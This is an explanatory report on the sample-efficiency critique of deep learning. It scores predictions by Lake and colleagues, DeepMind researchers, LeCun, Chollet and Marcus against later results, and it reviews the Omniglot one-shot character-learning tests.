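# The sample-efficiency critique of deep learning, 2015 to 2026: what it predicted and what happened

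## What sample efficiency means and how a prediction about it can be scored

Sample efficiency is a measure of how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If two people pass the same driving test, one after twenty lessons and the other after sixty, the first was the more sample-efficient learner. From about 2015, cognitive scientists and some machine-learning researchers criticized deep learning, the technique behind today's prominent AI systems, for needing far more data than people do. They took the difference as a sign that the technique lacked something, and some of them expected this to limit what it could ever achieve.

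Developers later trained deep learning systems on far more data, and the systems gained many abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by 2025 such systems were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of human gold medallists, after initial training on billions or trillions of examples. Whether a result like that refutes a critic depends on what the critic predicted and on what counts as data.

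### How a deep network learns

A neural network consists of many simple units, arranged in layers, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights together determine the network's output for each input. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the output is useless. Training repeats one cycle a very large number of times: the network processes some examples, a formula measures the error in its output, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how changing each weight would affect that error. Each weight then moves slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The glossary in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, a critique by Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), describes this as a series of small adjustments. Small steps are one reason the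 method uses so much data. A single example barely moves the weights, and a step large enough to learn it at once could spoil what the network had learned from others.

Developers train large systems in stages. The first stage, pretraining, is general and uses a very large body of data. A language model in this stage learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text, which takes weeks or months. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights further on a narrower dataset, such as medical images or answers to customers. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task.

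In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards and penalties for what it tries, without being shown correct answers. Training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. A model-free system learns directly which action to take in each situation. A model-based system also learns to predict how its environment will respond, and uses those predictions to plan. This can improve sample efficiency, because a trial inside the learned model can replace a trial in the world.

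In in-context learning, a model adapts its output to an instruction or examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI studied this systematically in GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. They called the setting zero-shot when the prompt held only an instruction, one-shot when it held one example and few-shot when it held more, typically 10 to 100. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers also use "one-shot learning" more broadly, for learning any new concept from a single example.

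The last term is the prior, which is what a learner already assumes or knows before it meets a new task. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with a puzzle in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* Learners are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and have to guess another valid string. One offers "3,4 -> 5", thinking of the number line. Another offers "3,4 -> 3", because it shares more characters with the original. Both answers fit the example, so only the learner's assumptions can decide between them. The better a prior suits the task, the fewer examples the learner needs. Priors can come from evolution, a programmer's design or earlier learning, so pretraining itself gives a network a prior. Griffiths and colleagues stress that a pretrained network may have quite different biases from one that starts from scratch.

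### Three ways to count the data

There are several valid ways to count the data a system needs. The blank-start count is all the data the system has taken in since it knew nothing. The new-task count is the number of extra training examples it needs to learn one more task after all its earlier learning. The prompt count is the number of examples a user has to put in the prompt, with no further training.

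An invented case shows how much these counts can differ. Suppose a small library has its own shelf code, in which *The Hobbit* by Tolkien, published in 1937, becomes TOL-37-H. An adult volunteer studies five conversions and then gets nine out of ten new ones right. A language model with the same five conversions in its prompt does equally well, so the two are equal on the prompt count. But the volunteer has encountered perhaps 100 million words in her life, and the model was pretrained on a trillion, so the model used 10,000 times as much data on the blank-start count. If an engineer instead fine-tunes the model and needs 500 conversions to do it, the model needs 100 times as many as the volunteer on the new-task count. The ratios of 1, 100 and 10,000 are all correct for the same model and task.

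Dividing the pretraining data among many tasks does little to narrow the gap. If the model and the volunteer each go on to learn a thousand tasks, the model has used a billion words per task and the volunteer 100,000, so the ratio is still ten thousand. The ratio shrinks only if the model does many more tasks than she does, which may be true of a commercial system with many users.

Much confusion comes from comparing two different counts. A network with no pretraining might need 50,000 conversions to learn the shelf code, while the volunteer needs five, but the network's figure measures learning from a blank start and the volunteer's measures only learning a new task. Critics knew of this objection and had an answer to it, but readers still need to know which count is on each side of a startling ratio before they interpret it.

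Brown and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 came closer to human sample efficiency when it was used, but that in pretraining it still saw far more text than a person sees in a lifetime. They also questioned what the number of examples in a prompt measures, since the examples may teach the model a new task or only indicate which familiar task the user wants. They thought the model probably learned invented words from the prompt and must have learned translation in pretraining, with other tasks somewhere in between. If the library had posted its shelf code online before the model was trained, the model might have already learned the code in pretraining, and the five examples might only have indicated that it should be used.

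A more recent experiment separates the counts almost completely. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) pretrained a fairly small model, with 300 million weights, on 150 billion tokens that contained no human language. A new random process generated each training sequence, so memorizing earlier sequences didn't help, and the model could improve only by getting better at inferring the pattern behind a sequence from its opening. They then froze the weights and fed in Wikipedia text in six languages. They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode the next byte given the model's predictions, where eight means pure guessing. After a million bytes, about two novels' worth of English, the figure had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language.

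This model learned to predict English from a million bytes of English text. Counting its earlier training, which included no English, the total is 150 billion tokens plus the million bytes. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich argue that the gap in data between children and language models, which they put at six orders of magnitude, reflects a difference in prior knowledge. Their result shows that training on artificial sequences can supply a useful prior for language. It is weaker evidence about children, because predicting bytes is a much narrower skill than speaking a language, and because the model required so much data to acquire this prior.

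### Three claims that often travel together

The critique contains three separate claims. The gap claim is that people learn from far less data than deep networks do. The missing-ingredient claim is that this gap exists because networks lack something people have, such as causal models (knowledge of what causes what) or compositional concepts (ideas built from reusable parts). The ceiling claim is a forecast that deep learning without that ingredient cannot reach some stated ability, however much data it gets. Writers often move from one claim to the next within a page, but each step needs its own argument.

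The gap could be as wide as the critics say even if nothing is missing from the learning method, for either of two reasons. A child learns the word "cup" while holding one, whereas a network trained on text is given the word only alongside other words. The network may need more text because text carries less information about cups than the child's experience does. Developers also had little reason to use less text while it was cheap and plentiful.

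A learner could also lack an ingredient without facing a ceiling. A pupil who never grasps how multiplication works could still memorize the product of every pair of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and would then get full marks on any test within that range. That takes a million facts, whereas a classmate who understands the method needed only a few dozen worked examples. A forecast that the pupil would never multiply three-digit numbers would have been wrong, but a forecast that the pupil would never be able to multiply arbitrary numbers would have been right. Whether a ceiling claim holds therefore depends almost entirely on how the critic described the ability.

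A critic can also make a ceiling claim without a gap claim, and the oldest versions of the critique came close to doing so. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John". A person who had learned English by memorizing a phrase book might know one and not the other. They concluded that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that can be rearranged, and that the mind is therefore not a neural network in its basic design, though a symbol system might run on one. Griffiths and colleagues recount that some people replied that specialized networks could be more systematic than this argument allowed, and others that people were less systematic. The psychologist Gary Marcus turned the point into an experiment in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). *Relations between Variables*,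 a chapter of the paperback edition (Marcus, 2003), describes a small network that learned to copy four-digit binary numbers, all of them ending in 0. Given 1111, it generally returned 1110, where people answer 1111. Backpropagation multiplies the change to a weight leading out of an input unit by that unit's activity, so the weights from a unit that is always 0 never change. Seven-month-old infants, by contrast, listened for two minutes to syllables in a pattern such as "ga na ga" and then distinguished that pattern from others in syllables they had never heard. A million more numbers ending in 0 would not have helped the network, because its problem was the kind of example it received. The number of examples became central to the critique only around 2015.

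### Scoring a ceiling claim

Supporting the gap claim requires measurement, and supporting the missing-ingredient claim requires an explanation that survives testing. Only the ceiling claim gives a forecast that events can settle, and that forecast has four possible outcomes. The table illustrates them with a made-up prediction that no network without a built-in model of its opponents' aims will reach club standard at a new card game within fifty games of practice.

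| Verdict | Meaning | In the card-game case |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Deep learning reached the ability as the critic specified it | A network with no such built-in model reaches club standard in forty games |
| Passed by another route | Deep learning reached it with far more data, or by other means, than the critic specified | It gets there after ten million games |
| Held | Deep learning has not reached it | No network gets there, or only those with the built-in model do |
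| Unsettled | The evidence is insufficient | A network gets there, but its pretraining may have included records of the same game |

The doubt in the bottom row is common. Brown and colleagues withheld GPT-3's results on several language-modelling tests because they found that its training data contained almost all of the test text.

A fair verdict uses the critic's own wording, including the hedges. Lake and colleagues wrote that building certain human-like representations from scratch "may be unfeasible regardless of how much training data is available". If a critic turns out to be wrong, the error should count less against one who said "may" than one who said "never". A claim that current systems cannot do something describes the present, so later progress does not make it false.

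The conditions on a prediction affect its score as much as the hedges do. Marcus restricted his result to networks that spread each variable over several units and learn by backpropagation, and he wrote that other sorts of models might escape it. A network of a different design that copies 1111 correctly therefore does not refute his claim. The amount of data is also a condition. If the critic specified a handful of examples, success after a million counts as another route, but if the critic said that no amount of data would be enough, success with any amount is a plain pass. When a prediction refers to learning "from a few examples" without mentioning earlier training, the scorer has to state whether the verdict rests on the new-task count or the prompt count.

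After a network succeeds, a critic can say that it must have acquired the missing ingredient during training, so its success doesn't test the claim about networks that lack it. This may be true. Lake and colleagues allowed from the start that networks might learn such structure from experience with related tasks, and a critic who said so beforehand deserves credit for it. But without independent evidence that the network contains the ingredient, this defence would make a ceiling claim impossible to refute.

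Outcomes also need dates. A limit that stood for eight years was useful to anyone planning research in those years, even if it was later overcome. In this report, "held" means only that a limit had held as of December 2026.

Lake and colleagues argued in 2016 that matching human performance, as some systems already did on particular tasks, does not show that an algorithm learns or thinks as a person does. A pupil who has memorized a million products can pass the same test as a classmate who works out the answers. Defenders of deep learning therefore cannot use test performance alone to show that a system trained on vast data learns as people do. But a critic who predicted that the system would fail the test was still wrong if it passed by a different method.

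## What the critics of 2015 to 2018 predicted

Four cognitive scientists, Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, stated the critique most fully. They released their paper as a preprint in 2016, and the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published it in 2017 with 27 commentaries and a response. Lake and colleagues wanted to list the abilities that let people learn so much from so little, and to persuade engineers to build them into machines. Their predictions about what networks could not do are scattered through the paper, and most are hedged.

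"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" contrasted pattern recognition, in which a learner finds features of its input that predict a label or a reward, with model building, in which it works out what produces its observations and can then use that account to explain, imagine and plan. A learner with a model needs less data because it can reuse the model for many purposes. Somebody who understands the Atari game Frostbite can switch to losing on purpose, or to beating a friend by a narrow margin, with little or no extra practice, while a network trained only to maximize the score would need retraining for each new goal.

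### The ingredients and how each would save data

Two of the proposed ingredients are present in infancy, and Lake and colleagues called them "start-up software". One is intuitive physics. By two months, babies expect objects to persist, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through each other. A learner with these expectations does not have to rediscover them for every new task. One hypothesis is that the mind runs something like a video game's physics engine, roughly simulating a scene to predict what will happen next. A person can use the same simulation to answer many questions about a tower of blocks, such as whether it will fall and what would change if the blocks were made of lead or two of them were glued together.

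Lake and colleagues described PhysNet, a network that Facebook researchers had trained to judge whether small towers would fall. It matched people on photographs and beat them on computer-generated images, but it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to answer this one question about towers of two to four cubes. People need far less practice for any such task, though Lake and colleagues acknowledged that people have had a great deal of experience with physical objects.

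The other piece of start-up software is intuitive psychology, which lets people learn from others' experience. A beginner who watches a skilled Frostbite player steer around the birds can infer that birds are dangerous without losing a life. A learner could rely on visual cues instead, for example by treating anyone who blocks another person's path to a box as hostile. That cue fails if the box contains something harmful, because blocking the path may then be helpful, unless the other person knew about the harm and wanted the box anyway. Each exception requires another cue and more data. Lake and colleagues thought networks could probably learn such cues and, with a tremendous number of examples, might approximate an infant's reasoning. They doubted that networks would learn or apply this reasoning the way people do.

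The remaining three ingredients concern how people learn a new concept. Compositionality means building the concept from familiar parts. A person who sees an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle already knows about wheels, platforms and handlebars, so only the arrangement is new. Causal knowledge is knowledge of how something was produced. A learner who represents a handwritten letter as pen movements can recognize it in another person's handwriting and also write it. Learning-to-learn means that earlier tasks make later ones easier. A learner can't tell from a single example how much a letter varies, and has to infer that from letters learned earlier.

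Lake and two co-authors had already built these three ingredients into a program that learned handwritten characters from single examples, and much of the argument rests on its success. That success shows that the ingredients are enough for fast learning in one small domain, but not that they are necessary or that a network couldn't acquire them from data.

### The objection from experience, and the ceiling claim

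Other researchers objected that an adult who picks up a new video game in minutes has played other games and spent decades among moving objects, while the network starts with no experience. Some advocates of deep learning also counted evolution as a very long pretraining phase. On this view, networks with the same preparation might learn new tasks just as quickly.

Lake and colleagues largely accepted the premise. They replied that people do have a much richer starting point and that the ingredients describe it. They took no firm position on how much of it is innate and how much infants learn. This is a reasonable answer, but if preparation explains much of the difference, the ratio of a network's hours of play to a person's no longer shows that the network's way of learning is worse. The argument then depends on whether networks can acquire a similar starting point through training.

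Lake and colleagues wrote that training conventional networks on many related tasks "may not be sufficient to generalize in human-like ways ...", because earlier learning transfers well only if the learner represents it in the right form. Some researchers hoped that enough data, varied tasks and computing power would produce the equivalent of what evolution gave people. Lake and colleagues sympathized with this hope and thought it deserved exploration, but they were not sure it was realistic. They warned that building such representations from scratch might be "unfeasible" with any amount of data.

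Their reason was that training adjusts a network's weights but not its architecture, the pattern of units and connections. Evolution could also change the architecture, over millions of years, and in deep learning researchers did that by hand. The claim therefore applies to gradient descent, which uses backpropagation's results to adjust the weights in small steps that reduce error, in a fixed architecture. This makes the claim hard to score in one likely case, where researchers invent a better architecture and ordinary training in it then produces the missing representations. Read literally, the claim would have failed, because the architecture stayed fixed during training. But Lake and colleagues could answer that they had said a structural search might be needed, and that the researchers had carried it out.

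Other passages soften the claim. The paper predicts that future networks will look very different and may have intuitive physics, causal reasoning and the other abilities, either built in or learned. It also limits its argument to AI that takes inspiration from human thinking. By its own account, it has "little pertinence" for engineers who ignore psychology, and a footnote cites a textbook's remark that artificial flight succeeded once inventors stopped imitating birds.

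This exemption does not cover everything in the paper. According to a section on applications, "Perfect autonomous driving requires intuitive psychology", on the grounds that a driver has to work out whether a pedestrian is paying attention or about to chase a ball into the road. According to the same section, robots and phone assistants cannot be pretrained on every concept they will meet, so they should learn new ones from a few examples. A car has to avoid pedestrians whether or not its designers care about human thinking, so any self-driving system can test the claim about driving.

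### The reply from DeepMind

Of the 27 commentaries, *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, by 19 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, came closest to a rival programme. Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) accepted the list of ingredients, including the need for internal models, but disagreed about who should build the models. Engineers can write down a model of physics or of people's goals because mature sciences of both exist, but the researchers asked who could do the same for human dialogue, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. They preferred autonomy, with systems learning their own models and as little hand-engineering as possible.

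Lake and colleagues had faulted a DeepMind network for needing extensive pretraining, although it could draw plausible new versions of a character after seeing it once. Botvinick and colleagues replied that the critics' own program also depended on prior experience, that of its designers. They did not see why a pre-installed model was better than a learned one. A person who decides that a program should represent letters as pen strokes draws on a lifetime of reading and writing, which they called the designer's own "pretraining". They were right that the blank-start count for the critics' program should include something for its designers' knowledge, though nobody knows how to measure it. The point is weaker against the comparison with people, because no engineer builds knowledge into an infant. Lake and colleagues had also conceded that their program came with structure that people might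 learn, and that a human-like machine should eventually learn it too.

Lake and colleagues had proposed that a network that had really learned the physics of bouncing balls should cope with a different number of balls, and said nobody had yet tried this. Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind pointed to a 2016 neural network that learned the dynamics of physical systems and generalized to numbers of objects it had not been trained on. Both sides could cite this result, because the network had passed a test the critics set, but its designers had built in the assumption that the world contains objects and relations between them, much as the critics recommended.

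In their commentary, Botvinick and colleagues also disputed the view that learning is a slow adjustment of weights. Some new networks had a separate memory that could store information in one step. In others, slow training over many tasks produced a network that could adapt rapidly to a new one. In the journal version, they wrote that although the training might be slow, the resulting network could use a few data points to imitate, infer or predict. This is also a forecast, and it implies that the same system can need many examples to train from scratch but only a few in a prompt to learn a new task. They noted that new techniques were already reducing the amount of play that model-free systems needed to learn games, but agreed that getting more knowledge out of limited data remained a key challenge.

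The critics replied in Lake, Ullman and colleagues' *Ingredients of intelligence* (2017). They sorted the disagreements into old debates about nature and nurture, about whether people's everyday theories are coherent or fragmentary, and about symbols, and hoped to move beyond all three. They also softened their position on symbols. The preprint had described human representations as often "symbolic and relational", and had inferred that the brain is unlikely to rely on gradient-based learning alone. The journal version omits that sentence. In the response, they accepted that the ingredients might exist in an architecture with no symbols in the conventional sense, though they expected supporters of symbols to find states in it that worked like symbols. This concession makes the missing-ingredient claim easier to accept but much harder to refute, because almost any successful network might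 turn out to have the ingredients in some form.

Other commentators thought the list was too short and proposed adding emotion, a body, culture and the ability to set one's own goals. One group observed that learning from other people reduces the data a learner needs, and Lake and colleagues agreed. They said they had left such things out because they did not know how to begin building them. They thought their own challenge problems could "potentially be met in the next few years", but that more fundamental breakthroughs would probably be necessary before networks matched human model building.

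### LeCun and the training signal

Yann LeCun, who had helped to develop deep learning and led AI research at Facebook, agreed that machines lacked common sense and adequate models of the world. He blamed what engineers asked networks to learn. After DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016, a post on the news site Slashdot concluded that "true AI" needed no more big breakthroughs. According to Information Age's *DeepMind's AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook's AI chief*, LeCun called this "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong". He wrote that if intelligence were a cake, unsupervised learning would be the cake, learning from labelled examples the icing, and reinforcement learning the cherry. Engineers, he said, could make the icing and the cherry but did not know how to make the cake. He repeated the analogy that December in a keynote at NIPS, a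 leading machine-learning conference, and Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) describes how it spread through the field.

Unsupervised learning uses raw data without labels from people. LeCun meant one form of it, in which a system predicts any part of its input from any other part. In slides from the following month, *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) compared how much information each kind of learning supplies, measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Reinforcement learning provides an occasional reward worth a few bits. A label provides 10 to 10,000 bits per example. The next frames of a video provide millions of bits, although many of them are unreliable because the future is uncertain.

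He supported this with a calculation by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so the brain must set about 100,000 connections for every second of experience. That much information can come from the senses but not from rewards and instruction. On this view, a child needs few labelled examples because they have already done most of the learning by watching.

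LeCun agrees that there is a sample-efficiency gap, but thinks networks and gradient descent could close it if engineers find the right thing to predict. His position is easier to test than most because it implies that networks trained on prediction should pick up common sense, and then learn particular tasks from few labels. One of his examples of common sense was the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large", where knowing what "it" refers to takes some knowledge of trophies and suitcases.

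LeCun was less sure about the method. His examples of prediction included missing words and missing stretches of text, but the predictive systems he showed worked on images and video. A network trained to minimize its average error on video predicts a blurry mixture of all the plausible futures. LeCun considered generative adversarial networks an extremely promising remedy, though he said the results so far were far from a complete solution. In these, one network produces a possible future and a second is trained to distinguish it from a real one, which pushes the first toward a single sharp picture. A fair assessment should therefore judge his claim that prediction is the main source of knowledge separately from his guess about which data and technique would provide that knowledge.

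### Chollet and the limits of smooth functions

The boldest prediction came from François Chollet, the Google engineer who created Keras, a widely used neural network library. In *The limitations of deep learning*, an essay on the Keras Blog dated May 2017, he asked readers to imagine hundreds of thousands or even millions of descriptions of software features, written by product managers and paired with the code that engineers wrote to meet them. Even with that data, he wrote, "you could not train a deep learning model to simply read a product description" and produce the right code. He wrote that anything requiring reasoning, including programming and applying the scientific method, was out of reach for deep learning models "no matter how much data you throw at ...", as were long-term planning and algorithm-like handling of data.

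Chollet's reason was mathematical. A network turns its input into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Each layer moves the points a little, and training adjusts the movements until every input lands near its correct output. Chollet compared this to uncrumpling a ball of paper. Backpropagation works only if the movements are smooth, so that a small change in the input usually causes a small change in the output. A smooth function can estimate outputs for inputs that fall between its training examples, if those examples lie close together. Most computer programs are not smooth in this way, since changing one character in the input can change everything that follows. Chollet concluded that for most tasks, either no network of practical size would work, or training might not find one that did.

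The argument establishes that smooth functions suit some tasks badly, but not how badly, which depends on the size of the network and on how the task appears in the data. Chollet allowed for this with words like "practical" and "may", but the claim about data has no such qualification. The argument also covers only a single pass from input to output, not what a network could do if it ran many times and used its own earlier output as input.

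Chollet's wording also makes his prediction harder to score. He introduced his example as out of reach for "current" techniques, but dropped that qualification in the general statement that followed. A reader in 2017 could reasonably have taken the whole passage as a claim about the deep learning of the day or about deep learning in general. The second reading fits his argument better, because the argument rests on smoothness, a property that later networks trained in the same way would share. In a sequel on the same blog, *The future of deep learning*, he called for models closer to ordinary computer programs. He added that his considerations applied to any form of machine learning, including the self-supervised kind that LeCun favored, in which the data provide their own labels.

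Chollet's more lasting contribution was to distinguish "local generalization", coping with inputs close to the training data, from "extreme generalization", handling radically new situations with little or no data. He attributed the first to networks and the second to people. In his examples, a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, while engineers with a theory of physics need one or a few. A network learning to cross streets by trial and error would have thousands of fatal accidents, and would have to relearn most of the skill in a new city. Both examples assume that the network starts with no prior training, so the objection about prior experience applies to them too. Chollet later turned the distinction into a definition of intelligence and a test for it.

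### Marcus's ten concerns

By the end of 2017, Chollet thought that deep learning had reached "diminishing returns territory" in vision and speech. Gary Marcus quoted the remark at the start of *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the broadest statement of the critique. The paper listed ten concerns, beginning with deep learning's need for large amounts of data. Marcus argued that people can learn an abstract relationship from a definition. Someone told that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 knows at once whether they have any. Deep learning, he argued, had no mechanism for learning this way and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.

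Several of the other concerns describe the same weakness in other ways. Networks learn shallowly, and what they learn transfers badly to changed conditions. They have no natural way to represent hierarchy, such as a clause inside a sentence, and they struggle with inferences that go beyond what a text states. Engineers cannot easily give them prior knowledge, and they do not inherently distinguish causes from correlations. The remaining concerns are more about relying on networks than training them. Networks are opaque, they depend on the world staying stable, their answers cannot be fully trusted, and it is hard to build dependable products with them. A good part of Marcus's case could therefore still apply to a system that no longer needed so much data.

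Marcus's list contains fewer forecasts than its reputation suggests. Most of its headings include the words "thus far", so they describe deep learning as it was in 2018. Marcus granted that with infinite data and computing power, there might be little need for any other technique. His forecast, in the abstract, was that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" for the field to achieve artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence. He had in mind hybrids that combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. The forecast is hard to score, partly because people disagree about what would count as general intelligence. It is also unclear what counts as a supplement, since AlphaGo already combined neural networks with a conventional search program.

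Marcus also proposed tests, which are more useful than the forecast. One was to watch an arbitrary video or read a text and then answer open-ended questions about it, such as what motivates the main character. Another was to answer school science questions that require inference as well as retrieval. A third was to play many games, where learning one had to help with the next, which excluded systems trained on each game separately. The last was for a robot to put up a tent or assemble flat-pack shelves by following the instructions, without vast amounts of trial and error. The game and robot tests thus set conditions on how the system learned. Marcus thought no single test was likely to be sufficient.

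### The predictions in their own words

The critics rarely said what would prove them wrong, so the last column of the table gives an outcome that would contradict each prediction as worded. The table includes the DeepMind group's forecast because the defenders' predictions need testing too.

| Author | Date | Wording | Conditions | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | March 2016 | Researchers must solve unsupervised learning "before we can even think of getting to true AI" | "True AI" left undefined | Labels and rewards alone produce a system that meets an agreed standard for true AI |
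| Lake and colleagues | 2016 | Building human-like representations from scratch "may be unfeasible regardless of how much training data is available" | Gradient descent in a fixed architecture; "may" | A network without built-in ingredients acquires causal, compositional models, on evidence beyond its test scores |
| Lake and colleagues | 2016 | Training on many related tasks "may not be sufficient" for human-like generalization to new tasks | Conventional networks; "may" | After such training, a conventional network learns new tasks from about as few examples as people, and applies them as flexibly |
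| Lake and colleagues | 2016 | "Perfect autonomous driving requires intuitive psychology" | "Perfect" | A car drives faultlessly, in novel situations too, without representing what other road users believe or want |
| Chollet | May 2017 | "you could not train a deep learning model to simply read a product description" and write the code | Up to millions of paired examples; "current" techniques | A network turns a product manager's description into a working codebase |
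| Chollet | May 2017 | Reasoning and long-term planning are out of reach "no matter how much data you throw at them" | No limit on data | A deep network reasons and plans successfully on new problems, after any amount of training |
| Chollet | May 2017 | "our models can only perform local generalization" | Models of 2017, though the reason given is general | A deep network adapts to situations far from its training data with few or no new examples |
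| Botvinick and colleagues | November 2017 | Autonomous learning "has the greatest chance of success as we scale toward real-world complexity" | Generic built-in assumptions allowed | Systems with hand-built models of each domain do better in complex settings |
| Lake and colleagues | November 2017 | The challenge problems can "potentially be met in the next few years" | A concentrated effort; "potentially" | The character and Frostbite challenges remain unmet many years later despite such an effort |
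| Marcus | January 2018 | Deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" for the field to achieve artificial general intelligence | Finite data and computing power | Deep learning reaches general intelligence with no symbolic or other added machinery |

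## Tests of learning new characters and new command combinations

The critics built two tests on small domains, handwritten characters and simple movement commands. In domains this small, anyone can count the training examples and check whether a test item is really new, which is nearly impossible for a language model trained on much of the web. Omniglot (2015) tests whether a machine can learn a character from one example. SCAN (2017) tests compositional generalization, the handling of new combinations of known parts. Brenden Lake, first author of the 2016 critique, helped create both.

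### Omniglot and the program that draws

Omniglot contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. It has 20 drawings of each character, both as images and as recordings of the pen's movement. The challenge is to build a single model that can do five things as well as people:

- recognize a new drawing of a character after one example, among 20 characters from the same alphabet
- divide a character into the pen strokes that produced it, in order
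- draw new examples of a character after seeing it once
- invent characters that would fit an unfamiliar alphabet, given a few of its characters
- invent characters with no such constraint

The model can train on the 964 characters in 30 "background" alphabets before it is tested on characters from the other 20. In the drawing tasks, human judges try to tell the machine's drawings from a person's, so ideally they are right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

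Lake and two co-authors released the dataset with their own solution, Bayesian Program Learning, which represents a character as a small program for drawing it. The program builds strokes from a dictionary of simpler pen movements and specifies how the strokes join, such as one starting partway along another. It also adds random variation like that in human handwriting, so running it twice gives two slightly different drawings. The system learns from the background alphabets which movements are common and how much drawings of the same character vary.

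To recognize a character, the system works backward from its single example. It searches for several stroke sequences that could have produced the image, then adjusts each one to fit the test image. Feinman and Lake (2020), in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, describe a later model that follows the same strategy. In simplified form, its score for a match is

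score = Σₖ wₖ × P(adjusted strokes | sequence k) × P(test image | adjusted strokes)

Here wₖ is the probability that sequence k correctly describes the example. The next term shrinks as the strokes need more adjustment, and the last shrinks as the adjusted strokes fit the test image less well. The system computes this score for all 20 candidates and picks the highest. Because the stored program describes how to draw the character, the system can also use it to parse the character or draw it again.

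Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, reviewed the results three years on. Bayesian Program Learning made errors on 3.3% of recognition trials. People made errors on at most 4.5%, and could probably have done better, since they answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate. A simple convolutional network, the usual kind for images, got 13.5% wrong. The test has only 400 trials, so the program made about 13 mistakes and the network about 54. Judges correctly identified the program's new examples of a character 52% of the time, and only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. On the other three tasks the figure was between 49% and 59%. The program's success depended on all three ingredients its designers had built in: compositionality, causal knowledge and learning-to-learn.

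The program, however, started with more information than the networks. It learned from recordings of pen movements, and its designers had built in the assumption that characters consist of strokes, while the networks had only images. DeepMind's researchers had objected that this kind of knowledge is also a form of training.

### How easier tests flattered the networks

Networks soon scored much higher on Omniglot, partly because researchers had changed the test. The most successful new method was meta-learning, which trains a network on many small one-shot problems made from the background characters. The network gets better at one-shot problems in general, rather than learning to label a fixed set of characters.

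Most of this research used a 2016 version of the test that draws the candidate characters from different alphabets, making them easier to tell apart. That version also had more background alphabets and included copies of each character rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees as new characters, which together raised the number of background characters from 964 to 4,800.

Lake and colleagues retrained the prototypical network, a leading meta-learning network, on the original test to see how much the changes mattered. The table shows error rates, with a dash where they listed no result.

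| Learner | Original test, 30 background alphabets | Original test, 30 alphabets plus rotated copies | Original test, 5 background alphabets | Easier test, candidates from different alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | at most 4.5% | – | – | – |
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% | – | 4.2% | – |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | – | 23.2% | – |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 6.0% | 30.1% | 4.0% |

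On the original test, the prototypical network did no better than the simple network of 2015, and it did worse with five background alphabets. Its 4.0%, which looks like human performance, came on the easier test.

Lake and colleagues consider training on five alphabets closer to human experience, since most people learn to read and write only one or a few. That is true of alphabets, but a person has also spent years looking at things, while the network had to learn everything about images from roughly 146 characters. The five-alphabet result shows how valuable a good prior is when data are scarce, but not that an engineer has to supply it.

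The 2019 report called the challenge unmet mainly because nobody else had attempted all of it. Feinman and Lake tabulated nine later models and found that five had tried only recognition and none more than three of the tasks. Networks that drew characters often produced poorly formed strokes, or varied them too much or too little. The most accurate network got 1.5% wrong on the original recognition test, but it was trained on rotated copies and distorted images and could only compare characters. Lake and colleagues believed that the key to all five tasks was a model with real causal and compositional parts, "whether learned or built in".

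### Progress on Omniglot since 2019

A network passed the original recognition test in 2021. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) describes how it was trained to judge whether two images show the same character. The network divides each image into a grid of 256 regions and applies attention, a mechanism that relates every part of an input to every other, first within each image and then between the two. Trained on the 30 original alphabets without rotated copies, the network had an error rate of 2.5%, lower than that of people or Bayesian Program Learning.

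Polis and Ilin also report a perfect score, but they got it by adding the constraint that each of the 20 test images belongs to a different character. This is true of the test, but it allows a confident match for one image to rule out candidates for the others, so the 2.5% figure is the fairer comparison.

This network had no built-in knowledge of how people draw. When Polis and Ilin gave it pen trajectories instead of images, its error rate rose to 14.5%, so stroke information does not always help a learner. With five background alphabets, the image version got 21% wrong, against about 4% for Bayesian Program Learning. Adding rotated copies as extra training characters reduced this to 4.9%. A network has therefore passed by the standard of the original test, but with five alphabets it came close to Bayesian Program Learning only when trained on these added characters.

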